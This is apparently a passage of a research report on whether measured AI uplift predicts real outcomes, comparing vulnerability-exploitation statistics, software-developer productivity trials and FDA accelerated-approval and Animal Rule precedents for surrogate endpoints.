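The share of flaws that were exploited fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025. If 1.4% applies to the 100,222 flaws it had counted by 13 November 2026, about 1,400 had already been exploited that year, nearly 60% more than in all of 2025, with seven weeks left.

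That estimate may be too high. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports only 495 newly exploited flaws between January and June. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, the monthly number would have to rise from about 80 in the first half of the year to about 200 after June. Either attackers became much more active in the second half, or the 1.4% is the first-half figure applied to a total that has since grown. Other counts mostly show a smaller rise.

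| Who counted | Comparison | Recorded flaws | Newly exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Cisco Talos | Autumn 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% on the US government's list |
| Google | January to August 2026 with all of 2025 | Monthly number doubled between January and August | 141, compared with 127 |
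| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier | Serious flaws doubled, to 8,539 | Roughly steady, at 40 |

The figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, come from Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google's come from Greig (2026), in *Google*, and those in the last row come from the security firm Rapid7 (2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, 67% more per month than in 2025. VulnCheck's total is much larger than Google's because each organisation has its own standard for counting a flaw as exploited. The trends are more comparable than the totals, and in all four counts exploitation grew more slowly than discovery, or hardly at all.

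### Delay and changes in reporting

A delay between the registration of flaws and their exploitation could explain part of the gap. The "exploited share" is the number of flaws first seen exploited in a given period divided by the number registered in that period, and the two groups overlap only partly. Suppose people register 1,000 flaws a month and attackers exploit 2% of them, always six months later, so the share is 2%. If registrations double, attackers still exploit 20 flaws a month for the next six months, and the share falls to 1%. It returns to 2% when attackers start exploiting the new flaws, at the same rate and after the same delay as before.

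The delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation varies widely. Garrity found that the median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers may be getting faster, but a surge in new flaws would lower the median even if they weren't, because more of the flaws available to them would be recent. In *Don't swing at everything*, Cisco Talos reported that the list of exploited flaws had grown by only 13% around the middle of the year, compared with the 37% it reported in October. A delay before exploitation would produce this pattern, although the two comparisons may not cover the same length of time.

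One of Garrity's figures largely avoids the problem. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were under attack within 31 days, against 196 and 194 in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. This is the best evidence in these counts that early exploitation had not risen sharply by the summer. It doesn't cover later exploitation or the months since.

Changes in reporting affect both numbers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes of the rise in recorded flaws, such as organisations clearing backlogs and giving many open-source projects sustained attention for the first time. Garrity attributes much of an earlier rise in exploited flaws, from 2024, to security firms starting to register flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for building websites.

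The count of exploited flaws also depends on who is monitoring for attacks. In November 2026 VulnCheck published many flaws in OpenEMR, a program for medical records, and set up decoy systems to see whether anyone would attack. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, starting within a day of the first batch of flaws being published. The attackers used eight flaws, none of which was on the US government's list, and VulnCheck might have missed them too without the decoys.

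This case also shows that the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm. Attackers used eight flaws in a thousand attacks, and the attacks on decoys hurt no patients. Talos points out that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and reuse the same ones against many organisations. AI could therefore help them attack far more victims without making the list of exploited flaws any longer.

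### Flaws that AI found, and attackers who used it

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. Garrity concludes that flaws found by AI are not inherently more dangerous. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. The comparison is also uneven, because many of these flaws were recent, while the overall figure includes older flaws that attackers had taken years to exploit. A fairer test would compare flaws registered in the same month and follow them for the same length of time.

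Reports by technology companies show that some attackers use AI, whereas no successful biological attack is yet known to have involved it. In May 2026 Google said it had stopped hackers who used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw for planned mass attacks, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that analyses by AI companies have found government-linked groups using AI tools in their operations.

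These reports show that people attempt attacks with AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it. Skilled hackers may use AI for work they could have done themselves, just as skilled programmers do. The companies also know only about the attacks they detect, so better monitoring will increase the number of reports even if the number of attacks stays the same. Several of the companies also sell products that protect against such attacks.

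### The same tool on both sides

An AI model that finds flaws can help both the people who want to exploit them and the people who want to fix them, whereas a drug for high blood pressure doesn't also make the disease stronger. In the simplest mathematical model of this race, attackers and defenders find any given flaw at steady rates *a* and *d*, and whoever finds it first wins. The chance that the attackers win is *a* / (*a* + *d*). Suppose the two sides start out with equal rates and AI doubles the rate of any side that has it.

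| Who has AI | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Flaws that attackers find first, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Both sides | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Attackers only | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| Defenders only | 1 | 2 | 33 |

An uplift study would find the same doubling in each of the last three rows, but harm could rise, fall or stay the same depending on who gets access. This is another reason why a stable exploited share is hard to interpret. When defenders find a flaw that attackers would never have noticed, the total goes up and the share goes down, but nobody is safer. Finding one that attackers were about to use prevents real harm, but its entry in the catalogue looks the same.

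Defenders had a head start in 2026 because Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, 2026). Garrity argues that giving defenders such models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, and considers the danger overhyped relative to the evidence so far. Epoch AI expects that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The two views are compatible. The figures for the first half of 2026 come mostly from a time when attackers did not have the strongest model, so they are poor evidence of what happens when attackers get one.

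After finding a flaw, defenders also have to confirm it and write a fix, and then every user has to install the fix. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published entries in the catalogue. Many of the rest may not have been checked or fixed yet.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can study it to work out what was wrong. If this takes them 20 days, a firm that installs every fix within 14 days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to four days, the same firm is exposed for up to ten days per fix, even if defenders found every flaw first. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI this way than to search for unknown flaws. They describe a serious flaw that another firm's AI agent discovered in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the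 flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

Firms may also take longer to install fixes as the number of fixes grows. Microsoft's monthly release covered about 100 flaws before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, according to Talos. Attackers were known to have exploited only one of those 1,415 when Microsoft released the fixes, but that count excludes later attacks on firms that took weeks to install them.

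Defenders may gain the advantage in the long run. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through decades of old code and developers use it to check new code before release. It cites an earlier class of flaw that researchers first recognised in 2000, with discoveries peaking in 2005. If discoveries follow the same pattern, AI could keep giving attackers a large uplift on test systems while causing less and less harm. But users would have to install the new versions of their software, and more than a third of the flaws that attackers actively exploit date from 2025 or earlier.

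### What a validation would need

These counts support a strong link between AI and the discovery of flaws, and suggest a weaker, less certain rise in exploitation. They can't validate uplift as a surrogate for harm, because none pairs a measured uplift with a measured effect on losses, and trial-level validation needs many such pairs. Researchers could measure how much each new model helps people with the same hacking tasks, record when attackers and defenders got access to it, and track attacks on a fixed set of decoys. Changes in reporting, which affect the official lists, would not affect the decoy counts. But, as with biological attacks, it would be hard to separate the effects of models released close together.

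Researchers could run a randomized trial of AI tools with defenders, though not with criminals. Insurers would be well placed to do this. Hinton mentions that the insurer Coalition already warns its customers about newly exploited flaws. An insurer could offer an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws to randomly chosen customers, measure how much faster they fix a set of test flaws, and compare their claims with other customers' claims a year later.

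Suppose 5% of firms normally claim for a cyberattack each year. If the tool cut that to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it halved the rate, about 900 would be enough. Repeating the trial with different tools would produce the pairs of effects that validation requires, at least for defence. However, attackers who fail to get into the protected firms may turn to the unprotected ones, a complication that drug trials rarely face. This would raise claims in the control group and make the tool look better than it is.

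## From faster tasks to productivity

Programmers' work is easier to study than crime. A firm can give an AI tool to a random half of its staff, and computers record nearly everything programmers do. Researchers have therefore measured AI's effects at every stage from the time a task takes to the value users get. The effects on the amount of code are often very large, but they get smaller at each stage closer to the value users get.

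### One small web server

The best-known result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave a random group of them Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. The server only had to read a text request and return a text reply, and participants could see the 12 tests it had to pass. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

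Only 35 people in each group finished, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. The comparison of times includes only those who finished, so the two sets of people compared may differ despite randomisation. For instance, if Copilot helped some slower programmers to finish, their times would have raised the group's average and hidden part of the benefit.

The surrogate was the time taken on one set task, and people soon used it to predict programmers' productivity in general. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the result from that task is the productivity figure that appears most often in the literature it covers, and every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller effect. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task that was closer to their normal work. They estimated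 that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

### Developers on their own projects

In both experiments, the researchers chose the task. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) instead asked 16 experienced developers to list work they already planned to do, such as fixing a bug. This produced 246 tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The surrogate was still the time taken, but on real work. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

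Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI, and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. A surrogate endpoint can fail in the same way, by predicting which patients will do well but not whether the drug helps them.

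Tasks with AI also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. A manager who judged the developers by lines of code would have seen a large gain, even though they were taking longer. The extra code might have been worth the time, for example if developers used AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped. But in that case the slowdown should have been larger among developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks, and it was smaller.

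Interviews and screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to AI code. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten rules that weren't available to the AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

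### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). The tools had probably improved, but both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data unreliable.

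The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

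Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on tasks that make up 30% of a developer's work, and 5% on the rest. The overall saving is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%

If the developer keeps all the tasks of the first kind out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before they are randomised. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall.

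The time a task takes has also become harder to measure. Some developers start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so they can't say how long either took.

### Twice as many pull requests

Researchers who can't recruit a control group can follow developers over time instead. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the main version. This count was a surrogate for the outcome, useful software.

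The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026.

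Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using AI, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the estimated gain then depends heavily on how one separates the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company.

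The developers don't seem to have inflated their counts, for instance by splitting one change into two, as people can when a count becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI also raised output much more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 compared with a non-significant 12% in older ones. This fits the slowdown that METR found in large, mature projects.

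The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse. But this share is only a surrogate for quality, and the company had changed how it looked for faults. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews grew to cover 84% of pull requests. Faults that human reviewers would once have caught might not cause trouble until after the study ended.

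Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. The tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, although $856 a month is still small compared with most programmers' salaries. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

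### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for others to use) rose by 30%.

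The gain shrinks in a similar way for two of the three generations of tools, measured 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

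Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it at the start of a busy period. To check how much this mattered, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits rose by about 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for those who adopted agents, so busy periods probably don't explain most of the effect on commits.

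AI tends to write long-winded code, which may partly explain why commits rose less than lines of code, but it doesn't easily explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do at each later stage. People have to fit the changes together, review them and prepare the release, and they don't get more hours to do this when there is more code.

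Their model treats each stage as a combination of what comes from the stage before and new human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by G and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[0.75 × G<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25]<sup>−1/3</sup>

The 0.75 reflects how much a stage depends on the one before, and the −3 reflects how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort. The researchers chose both numbers to fit the results for autocomplete. Even if G is infinite, the next stage grows by only 59%, because 0.25<sup>−1/3</sup> is about 1.59. Releases come five stages after lines of code in the table, and applying the formula five times limits their growth to about 9%. An AI that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would therefore raise releases only slightly more than autocomplete did.

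Agents did better than this limit, presumably because they also help with later stages. The model is simple, and fitting it to the results doesn't prove that human effort is the cause. But it explains how a huge effect on the surrogate can go with a small effect on the outcome, without the harmful side effects that caused the surrogate paradox in medicine.

The results for individual tools allow a rough version of the test that medical researchers use across trials:

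| Tool | Effect on commits | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +199% | +29% |
| OpenAI Codex | +94% | 0% |
| GitHub's agent | +43% | +1% |
| Autocomplete | +36% | +10% |

Across the four tools, the R² between the effect on commits and the effect on releases is about 0.65, but that depends almost entirely on Claude Code. Among the other three, the tools that raised commits more raised releases less. This is not good evidence of a negative relationship, because the standard errors for releases are between four and eight percentage points and different kinds of people use each tool. But it does mean that nobody can yet predict a new tool's effect on releases from its effect on commits.

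### From releases to users

Software releases are only a surrogate for software that people find useful. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. The total number of ratings for each month's new apps, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also did not increase.

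The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. If a phone owner already has a good calendar app, a second good one adds little, however quickly someone built it. In that case, AI could keep raising the number of apps without raising their total use.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did little for consumers, but their data can't rule out some benefits. They counted only new apps, so they would have missed improvements to existing ones. Someone who builds an app for their own family may find it very useful even if it never gets ten ratings. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where a small program might save many hours of work.

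Effects on the whole economy are harder still to detect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers' use of AI chatbots to official records and found no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Their data predate the wide use of coding agents. Earnings and hours are also poor short-term surrogates for productivity, because employers can keep the gains and people may get more done in the same hours.

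### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and many firms rely on them, using workers' own estimates of the speed-up as a surrogate for the real one. The two trials that checked such estimates found errors in opposite directions. Participants in the Copilot experiment guessed that it made them 35% more productive, which was too low, while METR's developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. The two guesses were fairly similar, even though one group had become much faster and the other slower.

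People also do different work once they have AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was three times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

AI can speed up work by much more than it raises the value of that work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on important experiments and can now do the same experiments in 32 hours with AI. In the other eight hours, the researcher uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed-up is threefold. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as ten hours of experiments done without AI, the value of the week's work has risen by 25%.

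The value estimates may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven people reported a tenfold or greater rise on at least two of the questions about value. METR could see the public results of two of these people's work, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Records of what people do with AI avoid some of these errors, but they don't solve the problem of changing tasks. In another study, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings per person ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The researcher thought the true gains were substantially lower and treated these figures as a rough upper limit.

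### Counting the code that AI writes

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026), an article about Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Investors may therefore take the 90% as a sign of how close the company is to that goal.

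The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster a company works. If writing code takes 30% of a programmer's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the job takes 73% as long as before, and output rises by 37%. Checking the AI's code would reduce the gain further. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, but output per developer had only about doubled, and not all of that increase was due to AI.

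Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published in November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements could both be true if AI contributed a good deal to those gains without making overall progress unusually fast, or if they refer to different periods. Neither company has published a comparison with similar teams working without AI, so outsiders can't tell from these statements how much AI has sped up either one.

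Programmers who write more of their code with AI don't necessarily benefit more from it. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, which found that AI helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

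### A poor surrogate, a delay or a small effect?

Several things could explain why the gains in releases and use are so much smaller than the gains in coding. Coding activity may be a poor surrogate for useful software. The benefits may be real but slow to arrive. Or AI may have only a small effect even on coding, and the large figures may come from flawed comparisons.

The evidence for a small effect on coding was stronger in mid-2025, after METR's first trial. Since then, Demirer and colleagues have found that AI tools affect commits several times as much as a popular tool without AI. A separate study by He and colleagues found that developers' output rose when each of them started using AI, and hardly changed when the company announced its target. Still, some of the more cautious estimates are below 20%, and AI use was not randomly assigned in either study. METR suggests shorter experiments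 with higher pay, so that more developers would agree to work without AI.

If the benefits are delayed, releases should keep rising for years among people who have already adopted AI. There are some signs of this. The effect of agents on releases grew gradually, and at the company with the target, the estimated effect on pull requests rose from about 1.5 times after three months of AI use to 2 times after nine. He and colleagues compare this to office computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work around them.

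But the AI models were improving over the same months. Demirer et al. followed the earliest users of Claude Code and found that its effect on commits first fell, then rose sharply once a better model was available. The effect of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study period, stayed flat after an initial spike. Both results suggest that better models mattered more than practice, at least for coding. He et al. could not separate the two effects.

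Human bottlenecks currently seem the best explanation for why releases rise less than coding activity, because the gains shrink similarly across tools and reviewers' workloads have clearly grown. Coding activity is therefore a poor surrogate for the size of the gain in releases, though it may still indicate the direction. If AI becomes good enough to review and test code reliably, the same rise in commits could lead to a much larger rise in releases, and a relationship estimated from today's tools would be out of date.

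A large firm could test whether a shortage of reviewers is holding back releases by randomly giving some teams a new AI tool, some extra reviewers, some both, and some neither. If the shortage is holding back releases, the teams with both should gain more than the combined gains of the teams with only one. Every team could keep its existing AI tools, which would avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but the experiment would then measure only what the new tool adds.

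The firm would need to record commits, releases, faults and customers' use of the software for at least a year, to allow for delays. If many firms did this with different tools, researchers would have the pairs of effects they need to validate or reject commits as a surrogate.

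## Acting on a surrogate before it has been validated

Validating a surrogate can take decades, and people with fatal diseases can't wait that long. The FDA therefore approves some drugs based on their effect on an unvalidated surrogate, on condition that the company later measures the true endpoint. AI developers also have to decide what to release before anyone knows whether measured uplift predicts harm. But a wrong decision has different consequences in the two fields, and no later trial can measure the true endpoint for the worst kinds of AI misuse.

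### Three grades of surrogate

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three grades of surrogate, according to how much evidence supports them:

| Grade | Evidence that it predicts benefit | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still evaluating it | Further research |
| Reasonably likely | A strong biological or epidemiological argument, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval |
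| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical data | Ordinary approval |

The FDA has accepted many surrogates out of habit. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, nobody had published an analysis across trials that linked effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only three of the 37 had consistently strong links. Yet the FDA requires this kind of evidence for new surrogates that go through its formal qualification programme.

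By these standards, laboratory uplift is at best a "reasonably likely" surrogate for biological harm. The mechanism is plausible, since someone who can't do the laboratory work can't make a pathogen, but there are no data on harm. Benchmark scores are a weaker candidate because they have overestimated what people achieve with AI.

### Approve first, confirm later

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the drug must treat a serious disease and improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the disease is, and whether patients have other treatments. The company then normally has to run a trial to confirm the benefit.

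Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count 278 accelerated approvals up to 2021. They credit the system with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. But companies were often slow to finish the confirmatory trials. In 2022 government inspectors found that 104 drugs still had trials to complete, 35 of them past the original completion date.

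Congress tightened the rules later that year. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the conditions of the trial by the day of approval, and companies have to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, or the trial doesn't show the expected benefit, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the approval, though the company can still appeal. Under the new rules, the FDA took seven months to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a myeloma drug, compared with 11 months for bevacizumab in breast cancer and 30 for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, under the old rules.

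Starting the confirmatory trial before approval is important because once doctors can prescribe the new drug, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get the older treatment. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner if they had begun before approval. Researchers had the same recruitment problem with programmers who no longer wanted to work without AI.

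### How often the benefit appeared

Most of the evidence comes from cancer drugs. Kim and Prasad (2015) examined all 54 cancer drug approvals between 2008 and 2012 and found that 36 relied on a surrogate, according to The ASCO Post. After a median of 4.4 years, five of those 36 had been followed by evidence of longer survival, 18 had not, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA had given only 15 of the 36 accelerated approval. The other 21 had ordinary approval, which doesn't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit.

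*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, there was evidence of longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, no such evidence for 19, and no results yet for seven. But the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions were made without evidence of either benefit.

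This was possible because confirmatory trials often measured another surrogate. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, only 19 relied on overall survival, while 21 relied on progression-free survival and seven on tumour shrinkage. One went ahead despite a negative trial. Cliff told the AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug.

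Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that some of the drugs without a demonstrated survival benefit may still prolong life. Trials can miss the benefit because patients in the control group often get the new drug later, and because companies often run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who live longer whatever they take.

Early access can be worthwhile even if most of the drugs bring little benefit. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated its effects on 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. About 45% received a drug for a use in which it prolonged survival, and 48% for a use in which it did not. The whole group gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for more than two thirds of the gain.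 Medicare spent an extra $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It found better outcomes with most of the drugs it studied than with existing treatments. But it compared patients in ordinary care, where doctors choose who gets the new drug, and several of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech.

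### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, which clears the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its advisory committee had voted against ordinary approval, and several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three committee members resigned. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year, Medicare restricted its coverage, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

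There is a good case for early access to Alzheimer's drugs in general. The damage is irreversible and patients have few other options, so someone who waits years for another trial may lose the chance to benefit. Many patients would accept a drug that might not work. People involved in accelerated approval expect some of the drugs to fail, and a system that never approved a bad drug would probably reject many good ones.

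This argument is strongest when nobody has measured the true endpoint yet. For aducanumab, researchers had measured mental decline, and the results weren't good enough for ordinary approval. The FDA then turned to the surrogate. A later amyloid drug, lecanemab, slowed decline slightly in a large trial, so amyloid may be a useful surrogate for some drugs, but this evidence didn't exist in 2021. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to run a good laboratory trial and then rely on the same model's benchmark scores if the trial result was unwelcome.

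Regulators can also approve a drug that misses a threshold their own experts consider necessary. Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably expected to help. In the trials, dystrophin stayed below 1% of normal. The FDA approved eteplirsen anyway in 2016, and the company has continued to sell it despite missing the deadline for confirmatory results.

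### When nobody can run the human trial

Researchers can't run a confirmatory trial of a smallpox drug. Nobody catches smallpox any more, and it would be unethical to infect volunteers. In May 2002, a few months after the anthrax letters, the FDA issued a regulation for such cases, known as the Animal Rule. FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) explains that the agency can approve a treatment for a lethal or disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent because it works in animals. Companies must still test its safety in people. There are four conditions:

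1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the treatment prevents it.
2. The treatment works in more than one species that should respond as humans do, or in one species that is known to be a good model for humans.
3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival.
4. Researchers know enough about how the drug behaves in animals and humans to choose an effective human dose.

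The FDA doesn't usually require a company to explain how a drug works. People used quinine against malaria long before they knew about germs. But many treatments that worked in animals have failed in humans, so when there was no human trial to reveal such failures, the FDA also wanted to understand the mechanism. Dean and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers must rely on a known mechanism if nobody observes treated patients' outcomes.

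FDA's *Animal Rule Information* now lists 19 entries, including treatments for anthrax, plague, smallpox and nerve gas. Some entries are different forms of the same drug.

All four conditions have some counterpart in uplift studies:

| Animal Rule | Counterpart in an uplift study | How far studies meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Understanding how AI help could lead to an attack | Partly for the technical steps, poorly for motives and secrecy |
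| More than one species | Similar results with different tasks and kinds of people | Poorly, with one large laboratory trial of novices |
| Endpoint close to the real one | A whole project from start to finish | Partly, with separate tasks and no harm |
| Correct dose | As much skilled use of AI as a determined attacker would make | Partly |

The most important difference is that animal studies measure the true endpoint, although in another species, by exposing animals to the disease and counting how many survive. Uplift studies use human participants but measure a surrogate, such as whether a novice can grow cells in a laboratory. An anthrax drug that saves monkeys has at least prevented deaths from anthrax, whereas a novice who grows cells has not come close to hurting anyone.

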